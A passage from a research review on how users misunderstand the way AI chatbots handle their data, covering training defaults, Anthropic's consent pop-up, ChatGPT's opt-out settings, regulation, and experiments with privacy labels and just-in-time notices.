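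Other GPTs can call on an outside service, such as a library catalogue or a design tool. The user has to give permission, and the service may then receive parts of the conversation, depending on how the maker set up the connection. Most participants realised that outside parties received some data, but they disagreed about how much. One man thought a GPT for finding academic papers would pass on only an article's title and summary, even if he had typed his own name by accident. Others thought the outside service might get everything, including their login details.

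Some GPTs also ask the user to log in to another account, such as a calendar. Ten participants thought the login process kept their account details from the GPT's maker, but three worried that the maker or another company could see their passwords. A standard login gives the GPT a temporary key, so the maker doesn't normally need the password. One participant had clicked by mistake while making an invitation and was startled when her calendar opened.

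These mistakes can leave users too worried or too trusting. The woman with the CV worried about a maker who could not read her chat, while the man looking for papers may have trusted a connection that could pass on more than he thought. Ma and colleagues found that people who had made GPTs were more confident about where the data went than people who had only used them, who often answered that they didn't know. Makers had learned by testing whether they could read users' chats, but they learned much less from experience about what OpenAI or an outside service did.

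*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) examined 1,568 GPTs that offered outside services and found that 738 of them, nearly half, collected information from the conversation. Eight collected personal details they didn't need, mostly email addresses. OpenAI says it doesn't audit or control how these services use or store the data they receive, and it tells users to choose only GPTs whose connections they trust.

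OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs and move their makers to plugins. The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026. Plugins also combine instructions and files with connected apps, so users will still have to work out which companies receive their data. The change may make this harder for people who had learned how GPTs worked.

Sometimes nobody outside the company can tell where an app sends users' data, because the app doesn't disclose it. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, found nine that referred to AI providers without naming them. Someone who wrote about her depression in one of these apps could not find out which provider had received the entry or whom to ask to delete it. Another app, Rosebud, used three AI providers, so a single journal entry might end up on four companies' systems, including Rosebud's.

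### Which mistakes lead to the wrong variant

A mistake about data handling does not always change which variant a person would choose. The table groups the main mistakes by what people get wrong and lists what the employee might do if she held each belief. No study has yet tracked how these beliefs affect people's choices, so the last column is inference.

| What people get wrong | Mistaken belief | Possible effect on the employee's choice |
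|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | Only the assistant's provider receives what she tells an agent | She gives the sheet to an agent whose outside service may copy it |
| Who receives the data | The maker of every custom GPT can read its chats | She avoids a basic GPT that would have sent the sheet to nobody new |
| How long data last | The assistant's memory ends with the chat | She uses one account for private questions and for work she shows to others |
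| What deletion does | Deleting a chat also removes what the model has learned | She uses an ordinary chat and deletes it, when a temporary chat would have kept it out of training |
| What an opt-out covers | Opting out removes what the model has already learned | She pastes the sheet now and leaves the setting until later |
| What an opt-out covers | Opting out does nothing | She doesn't bother to look for the setting |

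When people use agents, the most serious mistakes are probably about who receives the data, because the user's ChatGPT settings don't apply to an outside service's copy. Some of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed made a related mistake about the law that binds the recipient. They believed that HIPAA covers an ordinary chatbot, which could lead someone to put medical records into a consumer account.

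Mistaken beliefs about deletion and opting out mostly affect when people act. Believing that opting out also covers earlier chats does no harm to someone who opted out before her first chat, but it could matter a lot to someone who plans to opt out after asking about the salary sheet, because that chat may already be in a training run. Believing that deletion is immediate has less effect on whether people choose an ordinary chat or a temporary one, because OpenAI's 30-day limit applies to both.

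Users seem to pay relatively little attention to how long companies keep their data. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, analysed about 2.5 million posts written between December 2022 and July 2024 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. About 30,000 dealt with security or privacy. Of these, 43.7% raised concerns about what data companies collect and 22.5% about how they use it, but only 9.5% about how long they keep it. Reddit users are not typical, and the forum's members may have become more worried about retention since the 2025 court order.

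Survey researchers have also paid little attention to employers, the readers employees care about most. The ten scenarios in the British survey covered the provider's staff, advertisers, hackers and the police, but none involved an employer reading someone's chats. More than half of the participants used chatbots for work. Some of them may have had accounts that an administrator could open, and the survey can't show whether they knew.

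## How policies, defaults and consent screens shape the choice

In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 150 of the 211 British chatbot users had not known they could opt out of training. Most of them could probably have found the setting in a menu or the rule in a policy, so they may not have looked. But companies also decide where to put the setting, whether it starts on or off, and how to describe it. Those decisions could keep people uninformed or lead them to agree to something they would otherwise refuse.

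The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people don't look for the information, a provider has to bring it to them, but if the screen steers their choice, a different screen could help even those who never read about data.

### Reading the policies

Research from before chatbots gives little reason to expect people to read privacy policies. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American who read the policy of every new website she visited would spend more than 200 hours a year doing so. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. NameDrop's terms allowed it to share users' data with their employers and required users to give up their first-born child as payment,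 and 98% of the students missed these clauses.

Chatbot privacy policies are about 54% longer than those of traditional software, according to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The study, which covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 developers, also found that the policies were written at college level and full of vague words. OpenAI's policy averaged about 2,800 words across its versions and xAI's about 5,600. At 250 words a minute, they would take roughly 11 and 23 minutes to read. *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (Cawley, 2026) gives a similar figure.

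Reading the policies once is manageable. McDonald and Cranor's estimate is so high because people visit many websites, whereas the keen users surveyed by Awan and colleagues had a median of three assistants, and someone could read three chatbot policies in about an hour. But the policies keep changing. Tao and colleagues found 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, or a new one about every two and a half months. Companies often changed their policies when they launched products, so the employee with the salary spreadsheet might have to reread a policy each time a new feature interested her.

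### What 28 documents disclosed

A careful reader would also have to know which documents to open. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed about their use of consumers' chats. They started from each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected whatever the sign-up screens, chat window and settings linked to. This gave them 28 documents, including policies, FAQs and other guidance.

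The researchers labelled passages by hand according to the practice each described, such as a use of data, a storage period or an exception for some group of users. They based most of their categories on California's consumer privacy law, took some from the GDPR, and added their own for subjects that neither law covers well, such as training data. A second team member reviewed each person's labels. They did not use a language model for the labelling because they thought it too unreliable.

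King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in the chat window of Amazon's assistant, Nova, which stated that the company might review and keep conversations to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "not specified".

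The paper is also inconsistent about Google. The text groups it with Meta as a company that offers no clear way to opt out, but the table lists it as offering one. Both descriptions are understandable, because Gemini has a setting that stops training, but it is called "Keep activity", which doesn't mention training.

For OpenAI alone, King and colleagues read six documents: the main policy, an addendum on data processing and four FAQ pages. At nearly every company, the secondary pages described practices that the main policy left out. The team found it challenging to piece the rules together and thought it might be practically impossible for consumers. They add that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary pages.

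So people's failure to read policies can't be the whole explanation. Someone who read an entire main policy could still have missed the rule she needed, because the company had put it elsewhere.

Organisations had the opposite default. The companies typically did not train on enterprise customers' data, and OpenAI opted organisations out unless they chose to share. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system that gives businesses more privacy than the public. At one point they write that "paying customers" have this protection by default, which is misleading because ChatGPT Plus subscribers do not.

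The study covers companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies did. Most of it describes policies as of May 2025, though the researchers updated it for Anthropic's new default that autumn. The main finding still held when Christakis compared policies in February 2026. ConductAtlas (2026) found that OpenAI's rule for organisations was also unchanged in July 2026.

King and colleagues want lawmakers to reverse the consumer default so that companies can train only on the chats of people who opt in. They expect most users to keep the default setting, especially when it controls something they can't see, such as where their data goes.

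### Anthropic's pop-up in August 2025

Anthropic was the last of the six companies to make training the default, and it had to ask existing Claude users to choose. From 28 August 2025, they saw a pop-up about new consumer terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" button and a small, less prominently placed switch that allowed training. Anthropic had already turned the switch on and introduced it with the words "You can help".

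The pop-up combined two decisions, whether to accept the new terms and whether to let Anthropic train on the user's chats.

| What the user did | What followed |
|---|---|
| Pressed "Accept" and left the switch on | Anthropic could train on new and resumed chats, and keep them for up to five years |
| Turned the switch off, then pressed "Accept" | Anthropic did not train on her chats, and the old retention period still applied |
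| Pressed "Not now" | She could go on using Claude, but had to decide by the deadline |
| Made no choice by the deadline | She had to choose before she could continue |

Choosing "Not now" only postponed the decision, according to *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a guide from India's institute of chartered accountants. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon* warned readers that they would lose access to Claude if they did not choose by 28 September. Anthropic now gives the date as 8 October, so it apparently extended the deadline.

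The change did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, including when customers used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. If the employee had both a personal Pro account and a company one, she should have seen the pop-up only in the personal account, which might have helped her tell the two apart for a few weeks.

One switch controlled both training and retention, so users could not let Anthropic train on their chats without also letting it keep them for five years. This link was easy to misreport. Tom's Guide first wrote, correctly, that the five years applied unless the user opted out, but its later article *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* said Anthropic kept users' data for five years "whether or not you opt out of training". Readers who believed this would have underestimated the effect of opting out.

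Anthropic promised better models and safeguards, and it also told people about the change more openly than some critics allow. It announced the change publicly, showed it on users' screens and, as Wheeler recorded, emailed them, although Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) calls the change "quiet". OpenAI had trained on ChatGPT conversations by default from the start, so many of its users may never have faced the question.

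An attentive user could make a real decision with this information. In *Should You Let Claude Learn from Your Chats?*, a writer for the technology newsletter TidBITS seriously considered leaving training on because he likes to help developers improve their products and tended to believe Anthropic's reasons. He doubted that a model would ever repeat his private details, but he turned training off because he expected AI to have unforeseen consequences. Solove would recognise this argument. Most users, however, don't write about software professionally and probably spent less time on the question.

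The Decoder argues that the design encouraged people to accept without thinking. The criticism seems fair, because agreeing took one click, while refusing took two and required the user to notice the switch. Someone who pressed "Accept" thinking the pop-up was only about new terms would also have allowed training. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many users left the switch on, and even that number would not show how many of them meant to allow training.

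The wording has changed slightly since then. In Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the setting is called "Help Improve our AI models" and appears under Privacy in the settings menu. The consumer terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, are blunter and permit training "unless you opt out". Even with the setting off, Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its safety systems to improve the models it uses for safety work, and it stores a conversation for up to five years if the user rates an answer in it. Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the setting is on.

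### Experiments with consent screens

To find out how much a screen's design affects people's choices, researchers have to show different screens to similar people. No published experiment appears to have done this with a chatbot's training setting, but there is good evidence from cookie banners and online sales.

Websites use consent banners to ask visitors for permission to track them. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people a browser extension that showed them different banner designs. Moving the refusal button from the banner's first page to a later one raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Offering more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the page or sat at its edge made no difference.

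Forty people is a small sample, but a much larger experiment found effects in the same direction. For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered nearly 2,000 Americans a paid plan to protect them from identity theft. When the screen simply let people accept or decline, about 11% accepted. A mild version recommended accepting and made people click through "other options" to refuse, and about 26% accepted. An aggressive version added more screens, some with a forced wait, and about 42% accepted.

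The mild version is more relevant here because Claude's pop-up was also only mildly inconvenient to refuse. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that aggressive designs angered people, while mild ones usually did not. A company that uses a mild design may therefore gain many extra agreements with few complaints. The mild version also had more effect on people with less education, so a default that a technology writer spots at once may still influence other users.

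These percentages can't be applied directly to Claude. Anthropic put the switch on the first page, unlike the banners that hid the option to refuse. People may also care less about training than about paying for a plan they don't need. If most people are as unconcerned about training as those Malki and colleagues surveyed, a default could decide the outcome for nearly all of them without going against what they want. The minority who mind would still need to notice the switch.

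A provider could settle much of this by testing consent screens on its own users. It could show one group a screen with the consent switch already on, another the same screen with the switch off, and a third two equally large buttons for yes and no. A week later, it could ask everyone what they had chosen and whether they were content with it. If the groups chose differently but remembered their choices equally well, the design would have swayed people who knew what they were choosing. If many in the first group didn't know they had agreed, the provider would have got their data without their understanding.

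A cautious default doesn't prevent every mistake either. In 2025, someone who shared a ChatGPT conversation by link could tick a box marked "Make this chat discoverable". A screenshot kept by the programmer Simon Willison shows the box unticked, with a line underneath explaining that ticking it could make the chat appear in web searches. People ticked it anyway, and extremely private conversations turned up in search results. OpenAI then removed the option.

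The people who ticked the "discoverable" box had just asked for a link to send to someone, and may have thought the box was part of the same task. Willison reports that some commentators were baffled that anyone could misunderstand it. Users had to tick the box to expose their data, and the explanation was right in front of them. Their mistake is therefore better evidence that people don't take in what they see than anything about Claude's pop-up, where the risky choice required no action.

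### ChatGPT's training switch

A company can also discourage people from opting out by making them give something up. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in 2023. For *"It's a Fair Game"* (2024), Zhiping Zhang, Michelle Jia and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users and examined the chatbots' privacy controls. ChatGPT's settings then had a single switch for chat history and training, so users who turned off training also lost their history. Users could opt out and keep their history through a separate form, but they had to find it through a help article. The researchers considered this a dark pattern.

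OpenAI has since separated model training from chat history. A user can now turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls and keep her chat history. She can also submit a "Do not train on my content" request through OpenAI's privacy portal. In Gemini, a user who turns off training still loses her saved history.

King and colleagues also criticise the new name. They think OpenAI's claim that sharing makes ChatGPT better "for you and everyone who uses it" is meant to make people feel guilty about refusing. That may be too harsh, because the claim could well be true, and people who want to contribute deserve to know that they can. Still, the name mentions only the benefit, and a hurried user would learn more from a neutral label such as "Train on my chats".

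Having two ways to opt out has left users who looked for both unsure what each one did. In September 2026, a developer argued in a widely shared thread that OpenAI might still train on the chats of people who had used only one. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) reports that Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said that either method was enough, which matches OpenAI's documentation.

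The same week, some users of the forum Hacker News complained that the switch had turned itself back on. One had turned it off the week before and found it on again that morning, and another noticed the change after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, several of them in the European Union, wrote that theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company takes "painstaking care" to respect people's privacy and goes well beyond its legal duties, but did not explain what these users had seen.

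These are only user reports, and nobody has shown that OpenAI reset the switch, deliberately or otherwise. The AI Downside suggests that some app updates or changes of plan might reset the setting. Users may also have misremembered what they clicked, or turned training off in one account and later checked another. Confusing two accounts would be a failure to recognise the variant, but the reports don't show whether this happened.

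An outsider could test the claim fairly easily by opening several accounts, turning the switch off in all of them, and recording its position before and after each app update, renewal or change of plan. She would then know whether and when the switch had moved, but only OpenAI or an auditor with access to its systems could establish whether the company had used any chats in the meantime.

Even when the switch stays off, feedback can override it, as the rules on thumbs-up buttons show, and users may not always realise that they are giving feedback. When ChatGPT offers two answers and asks which is better, picking one also records the conversation, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models. The employee might pick the clearer of two explanations of her pay without knowing that this can override the setting she had turned off. A short message at that moment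 would be enough to tell her.

### What regulators expect

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that a company might break the law if it started using people's data for AI training and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a 2022 staff report, advised companies against default settings that use people's information in ways they would not expect.

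Anthropic's change does not fit the first warning well, because the company told its users in advance and kept older chats out of training unless users reopened them. The warning may apply better to the secondary pages that King and colleagues describe, which companies can reword without emailing anyone. When the Stanford team wrote, the FTC had made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms they had built with it, but it had not brought a privacy case against a large chatbot developer.

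California's privacy law does not count agreement obtained through dark patterns as consent. But the law does not generally require companies to get consent before collecting personal data, and where they don't need consent, this rule does little for users. The law mostly gives people rights after collection, such as seeing the data or asking the company to delete it.

European rules are stricter where a company relies on consent. The Decoder points out that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent under the GDPR, and that the European Data Protection Board expects consent to be free, informed and unambiguous. In its guidelines on deceptive design in social media, the Board calls it "deceptive snugness" to start people on the most invasive setting and rely on them not to change it. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025), a study of web privacy policies and consent screens, summarises other guidance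 that refusing should be as easy as agreeing and that people should be able to withdraw consent easily. It also cites large audits that found widespread violations of the rules in cookie banners.

The Decoder concludes that Claude's pop-up "clearly fails" the European standard. That would follow if Anthropic relied on consent, but the GDPR also lets a company use personal data for a "legitimate interest" if people's rights do not outweigh it. Wheeler found that phrase in Anthropic's new policy, and every company in the Stanford sample that referred to the GDPR relied on legitimate interest. A provider that does so needs no prior agreement but must let people object. The switch would then legally count as a way to object, even though the pop-up presented it as a request for permission.

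People's understanding still matters under this approach. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board told regulators to consider whether people could reasonably expect a company to use their data in this way. A user who wrongly believes that paying for Plus keeps her chats out of training does not expect that use, and a regulator could ask whether the company did enough to correct her. The GDPR also protects the data of the forty colleagues in the salary spreadsheet, so the company would have to consider them too.

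## Which disclosures improve understanding

A provider that wants to correct users' mistakes about their data can rewrite its policy, publish a label, show a line of text on the screen or interrupt people before they send something. Researchers have tested versions of all of these but measured success differently. Some asked people to find a fact with the notice in front of them. Others asked what people believed after reading it, or observed whether they changed their behavior.

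Suppose the employee with the salary spreadsheet wants to know whether paying for ChatGPT Plus keeps her chats out of training. A notice can help her find the answer quickly, remember it when she opens ChatGPT a week later, and act on it by opening a temporary chat or removing her colleagues' names before pasting the sheet. A design can make the answer easy to find without helping her remember it or act on it, which accounts for much of the disagreement between people who favour labels and people who think disclosure is hopeless.

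### Labels as a way to look things up

The best-known evidence for labels comes from *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), in which Patrick Gage Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and two colleagues showed 764 people online a privacy policy in one of five formats. Companies already used two of the formats, the full text and a layered policy that puts a short summary before the full text. The other three presented the same standard facts in a fixed order, as a large table, a shorter table that left out the kinds of data a company didn't collect, or a short text in standard wording.

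Participants could consult the policies while answering questions about them. Those with a standardised format got roughly two thirds of the answers right, while those with the full text or the layered policy got fewer than half. Participants with a standardised format were also about a quarter to a third faster than readers of the full text, and they disliked the task less. Participants did about as well with the short text as with the tables, so the fixed wording and order may matter more than the table layout.

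Simpler formats don't always help. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* tested layered policies, a bulleted report with standard descriptions, and ordinary policies on 749 internet users, using policies from six companies. Participants couldn't reliably understand the companies' practices in any format. They were faster with the standardised formats but less accurate with the layered policies. Even in the later, more successful experiment, people using a good label still got about a third of the answers wrong.

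A label like this would suit someone comparing assistants before signing up. However, Kelley and colleagues paid people to look at the label, so participants didn't have to notice it on their own or remember it later.

### What browsers say about private browsing

Private browsing, which Chrome calls incognito mode, is the closest parallel to a temporary chat. Both keep activity out of the user's own history, but the company providing the service may still keep a record. Browsers show a full-page explanation each time someone opens a private window, so most users have had many chances to read it.

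Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, tested whether browsers' explanations of private browsing mode work. They gave each of 460 Americans one of 13 texts to read. Twelve came from real desktop and mobile browsers, but named an invented browser, Onyx. The thirteenth, a control, said only that engineers had carefully designed the mode to protect people's privacy. Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations, and could reopen the text at any time.

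Fourteen of the situations had the same correct answer for any browser. People who read the uninformative control text got 10.4 of them right on average. Only two texts led to significantly higher scores, both from desktop Chrome. Readers of the current version averaged 11.1, and readers of the previous version averaged 11.3. With 12 real texts in the comparison, one such result could easily be luck, but the two Chrome texts made similar points and had similar effects. Even so, each raised the average by less than one correct answer out of 14.

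The table gives the share of all participants who overestimated the protection in each way. The last column adds the most similar mistake someone could make about temporary chats, which Wu and colleagues did not study.

| Mistaken belief about private browsing | Share who held it | Nearest mistake about a temporary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Google won't save the searches of someone signed in to a Google account | 56% | The provider keeps no copy |
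| Websites can't estimate the user's location | 40% | – |
| An employer can't track browsing on its own network | 37% | An employer can't export incognito chats from a company workspace |
| The mode gives better protection against viruses | 27% | – |
| Websites can't see the user's internet address | 25% | – |
| The government can't track the browsing | 23% | A court can't obtain the chat |
| The internet provider can't track the browsing | 22% | – |

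Another 47% thought bookmarks would vanish, though a typo in the survey inflated that figure. People also underestimated the mode, with about 30% thinking Google could still link the searches of someone who had not signed in.

The mistake about Google searches shows how a true statement can mislead. Most of the people who made it (144) reasoned that private mode saves no search history. That is true of the list on the user's computer, but Google has a separate record. Similarly, a message that a temporary chat "won't appear in your history" would be accurate, but a user could easily take it to mean that OpenAI doesn't have the chat either.

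Some wording did improve understanding. Firefox's desktop text on private browsing warned that an employer or internet provider could still see which pages the user visited, but its mobile text didn't. People who read the mobile version were significantly more likely to think that employers, internet providers and governments couldn't track them. The desktop text never mentioned governments, so its readers may have concluded more generally that private browsing doesn't hide them from outsiders. The desktop text also made people more confident in their answers overall, although their total score was not significantly better than the control group's.

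Names and headings may undermine the explanations below them. Readers of Opera's mobile text, which was headed "Your secrets are safe", averaged 9.9, slightly below the control group, though the difference could be due to chance. One participant thought private mode must be safer from viruses because it "sounds and usually is more secure". "Temporary chat" is probably a less misleading name than "incognito chat", because it implies only that the chat won't last.

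### An experiment in which simpler notices failed

Omri Ben-Shahar, who argues against mandated disclosure partly because of its past failures, has also tested simpler notices. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) examined the techniques that lawmakers and consumer groups recommend for making privacy notices clearer, along with warning boxes that point out what readers would least expect. The experiment used a sham survey about sexual health and six versions of the same privacy notice, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*.

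The study's subject gave people a good reason to care about the notice. *Privacy Boilerplate* (2015), a summary of an earlier version of the study, lists willingness to disclose personal information among the outcomes. The researchers also measured how well people understood the notice. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes the conclusion that none of the techniques "help inform respondents or affect their behavior". Ben-Shahar (2017) went further in testimony to Congress, saying that simplified disclosures would have no effect on consumers or on the companies that collect their data.

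Inattention may not be the whole reason. In *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) asked large samples of Americans to read short extracts from the policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google. Some people saw vague descriptions of the companies' practices, and others saw explicit descriptions of the same practices. Many read closely, but the explicit wording made no difference to whether they thought they had agreed to the practices.

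The experiments gave people different tasks, which may be why these results seem to conflict with the success of Kelley's label. Kelley's participants had come to answer questions about privacy policies. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's had come to take a survey about something else and had to get past the notice to reach the questions. Wu and colleagues' participants fell in between, because the researchers told them to read the text but then asked about situations it often didn't mention.

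The comparisons also differed. Kelley and colleagues replaced pages of legal prose with a table, which made each fact much easier to find. Ben-Shahar and Chilton compared versions of one notice, so a better design had less to improve. The conclusion also depends on how success is measured. Someone who reads a clear notice and still answers intimate questions may trust the researchers, and Calo would not count that as a failure. But the notices did not improve people's understanding either, and his defence of notice does not easily account for that.

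An office manager choosing an assistant for a small firm is much like Kelley's participants, because she wants to know the rules and will look at whatever sets them out best. The employee wants to know whether she is underpaid, so she is closer to the people taking the sexual health survey. A label could help the office manager a good deal, but it might not help the employee unless something drew her attention to the relevant fact as she pasted in her data.

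### Labels in app stores

Apple has required a privacy label for every new or updated app in its App Store since December 2020, and Google announced its own version in 2022. For *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2023), Balash, Ali and colleagues collected the labels of about 1.6 million apps from July 2021 to October 2022. By the end, 70% of apps had a label.

Developers fill in these labels themselves, and Apple does not check them. Developers of about 42% of the labelled apps stated that the apps collected no data. Those who had to add a label to release an update chose this answer more often (50%) than those who added one voluntarily (41%). Some may have chosen it because it was the quickest way to complete the form. Balash and colleagues did not test whether the labels were accurate, but they cite a study that compared labels with the data that 5,102 apps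 actually sent and found that 67% of the apps had inaccurate labels. Interviews with 12 developers showed that many had misunderstood the categories and some had reported more collection than took place.

Labels can also go out of date. Only 18,698 of more than a million labelled apps changed their labels during the study. Chatbot policies change far more often, so an AI assistant's label would soon be wrong if the developer filled it in only once.

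Balash and colleagues also cite interviews with 24 iPhone and iPad users, which revealed a lack of awareness that the App Store had labels. But another study they cite found that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data collection. Both findings can be true if a minority of users read the labels and act on them. Such a minority could still put pressure on developers, provided the labels were accurate.

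Another weakness of app-store labels for AI assistants is that Apple gives each app a single label, while the data rules depend on the account. Someone who uses ChatGPT on her phone with both a Plus account and a company workspace would see the same label for both.

### What AI users ask for

For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans between August and October 2025 about what they would like to know. Twenty of them then sketched screens that would inform them better. The recruitment notice did not mention privacy. All but three used their favourite assistant at least once a day.

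People had rarely chosen their assistant because of privacy information. Fourteen people named popularity as a factor, and ten of them took it as a sign that the tool protected their data better. One thought ChatGPT was so big that if he had a problem, everybody else would have it too. Popularity may indicate better security, because a large company has more to lose from a breach. But it can't help anyone choose between variants, since the free plan, Plus and the company workspace all share ChatGPT's name.

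Most participants had tried to learn more at some point. Fifteen had consulted official documents, but 13 of them had only skimmed the text and the other two had asked an AI tool for a summary. One woman felt a little better after looking at a privacy policy, though she quickly got bored and didn't fully understand it. Eight participants doubted that the available information was credible, and three doubted that the privacy settings worked as described.

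When Cao and colleagues asked participants what was missing, nine wanted to know who could access their data. Five asked what the provider stored, trained on or inferred about them, and four wanted independent evaluations. One compared these evaluations to organic food certification and wanted both the government and accredited private bodies to take part. Three people were unsure whether their workplace monitored their use of AI, which an account label could show.

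Cao and colleagues sorted the sketches into five dimensions of design:

- modality, or whether the information is fixed, like a label, or interactive, like a page that answers questions
- granularity, or how much detail it gives
- explainability and reflectiveness, or whether a setting explains its effect and lets people reconsider before it applies
- findability, or how easily people can locate the information and the controls
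- timing, or whether it appears once, repeatedly or all the time

Every sketch included something fixed, such as a label, and eight had something interactive as well. People generally wanted a short summary before choosing a tool and finer controls once they were using it. Seven people asked for more detailed permissions, and some of them wanted to set these for a single session. Per-session settings would suit someone who asks about photosynthesis in one session and her salary in the next, but each extra setting is one more thing to understand. Some people suggested badges or banners that stay on the screen and show, for instance, whether training is on.

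These designs show what participants wanted, and Cao and colleagues are clear that nobody has tested whether they work. The session also asked participants to draw screens, which may have encouraged them to think of changes to the interface. They were unlikely to propose, for example, that the provider stop training on chats.

### Panels that interrupt the user

A just-in-time notice can respond to the text a person is about to send. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT with a panel that opened when someone tried to send a name, an email or postal address, a phone number, a social security number or a date of birth. The panel highlighted each item and offered to replace it with a label such as "[SSN]", a fake value or, for addresses and dates, a less precise version. It also had shortcuts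 to the training and memory settings and a privacy FAQ. Users could ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

Ten computer science students in the United States used the copy for two sessions of everyday tasks, such as summarising emails and searching a lease. They did not know the study was about privacy. In the first session, without the panel, eight showed no sign of thinking about sensitive information, and nobody opened the privacy settings. In the second, with the panel, three masked everything it flagged, five masked some of it, and two sent it all unchanged. Eight students looked at the shortcuts, and five of them changed at least one setting.

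Students always saw the panel in their second session, and no comparison group did two sessions without it, so practice may explain some of the change. Practice alone is unlikely to have led so many students to start masking names. However, this was their first encounter with the panel, and by the fiftieth they may press send without looking. The data was also invented, and the researchers could only encourage students to treat it as real.

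Several students relied on the panel too much. The researchers had deliberately left it unable to detect health and financial details. Four students noticed details it had missed, or suspected there were more, but did nothing. Only one went looking for them. Another student stopped masking after turning off training and memory, because he trusted the company's promise not to train on his data. Turning off training may have led him to expose more data to human reviewers and longer storage.

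The wording of a setting could also undo the panel's effect. One student said she would opt out of training, but after opening the setting and reading a description based on ChatGPT's own, she decided to leave it on. She may have found the reasons persuasive, in which case the notice gave her a real choice, or she may have responded to the description presenting sharing as a way to help.

In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), the same team reported what the students remembered. The students wrote down ways to protect sensitive information in ChatGPT at least a week before the first session and again at least a week after the last. The number who mentioned masking individual details rose from three to all ten, while the number who mentioned the training opt-out fell from two to one.

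The students seem to have learned what they practised. They had masked details repeatedly, while the training setting took one click at most. The question was open-ended, so a student who didn't mention the opt-out may still have known about it. But the result suggests that a shortcut can get people to change a setting without teaching them much about it, so they would lack that knowledge the next time they opened an account with training turned on.

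With the salary sheet, this panel would have flagged the forty names and missed the salaries. The employee could then have replaced the names and still asked whether she earned less than the others, as long as she kept track of which row was hers. Replacing them would protect her colleagues whichever variant she used, which no label or policy can do. However, the students found that the panel replaced every name with the same label or the same fake name, so the chatbot could no longer tell people apart, and one student kept the names for that reason.

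In a much simpler warning, Google asks Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see or Google to use. The warning gives a reason and mentions human reviewers, whom many users may not have thought of. But it is the same for a recipe and a salary sheet, and users have to work out for themselves what counts as confidential. The employee's salary sheet is plainly confidential, so to follow the advice she would have to give up on her question or take it to another service.

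No published study seems to have tested how many people notice Gemini's warning or change what they type in response. The panel study gives some reason to think a message would work better if it pointed to a particular item and offered to remove it, but nobody has compared the two directly.

### Asking a language model to explain the policy

Two of Cao and colleagues' participants had already asked an AI tool to summarise a privacy policy. In *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026) tested PRISMe, a browser extension that does this for any website. The extension rates the policy with a green, yellow or red smiley, shows a short assessment, and answers questions in a chat.

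Twenty-two people in two German cities tried the tool on a news site, PayPal, four online bookshops and sites of their own choice. All said they rarely or never read privacy policies. All felt that the simpler language had helped them understand, and one called the tool a "translator". But the study didn't test their comprehension, so it can't show whether they understood the policies correctly. Freiberger and colleagues cite an earlier tool by Sun and colleagues as evidence that language models can improve comprehension.

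Participants asked 368 questions, and the researchers checked every answer. Five answers contained invented facts. One of these said that outside auditors check how PayPal makes data anonymous, which PayPal's policy did not support. Twelve answers repeated flattering language from the policy, such as TikTok's "trusted partners". Another 12 left out relevant information, eight were too general, four misunderstood the question and two seemed to contradict themselves. That is about one fault for every nine answers, not counting 17 problems that arose when the extension failed to read a page fully or lost its links.

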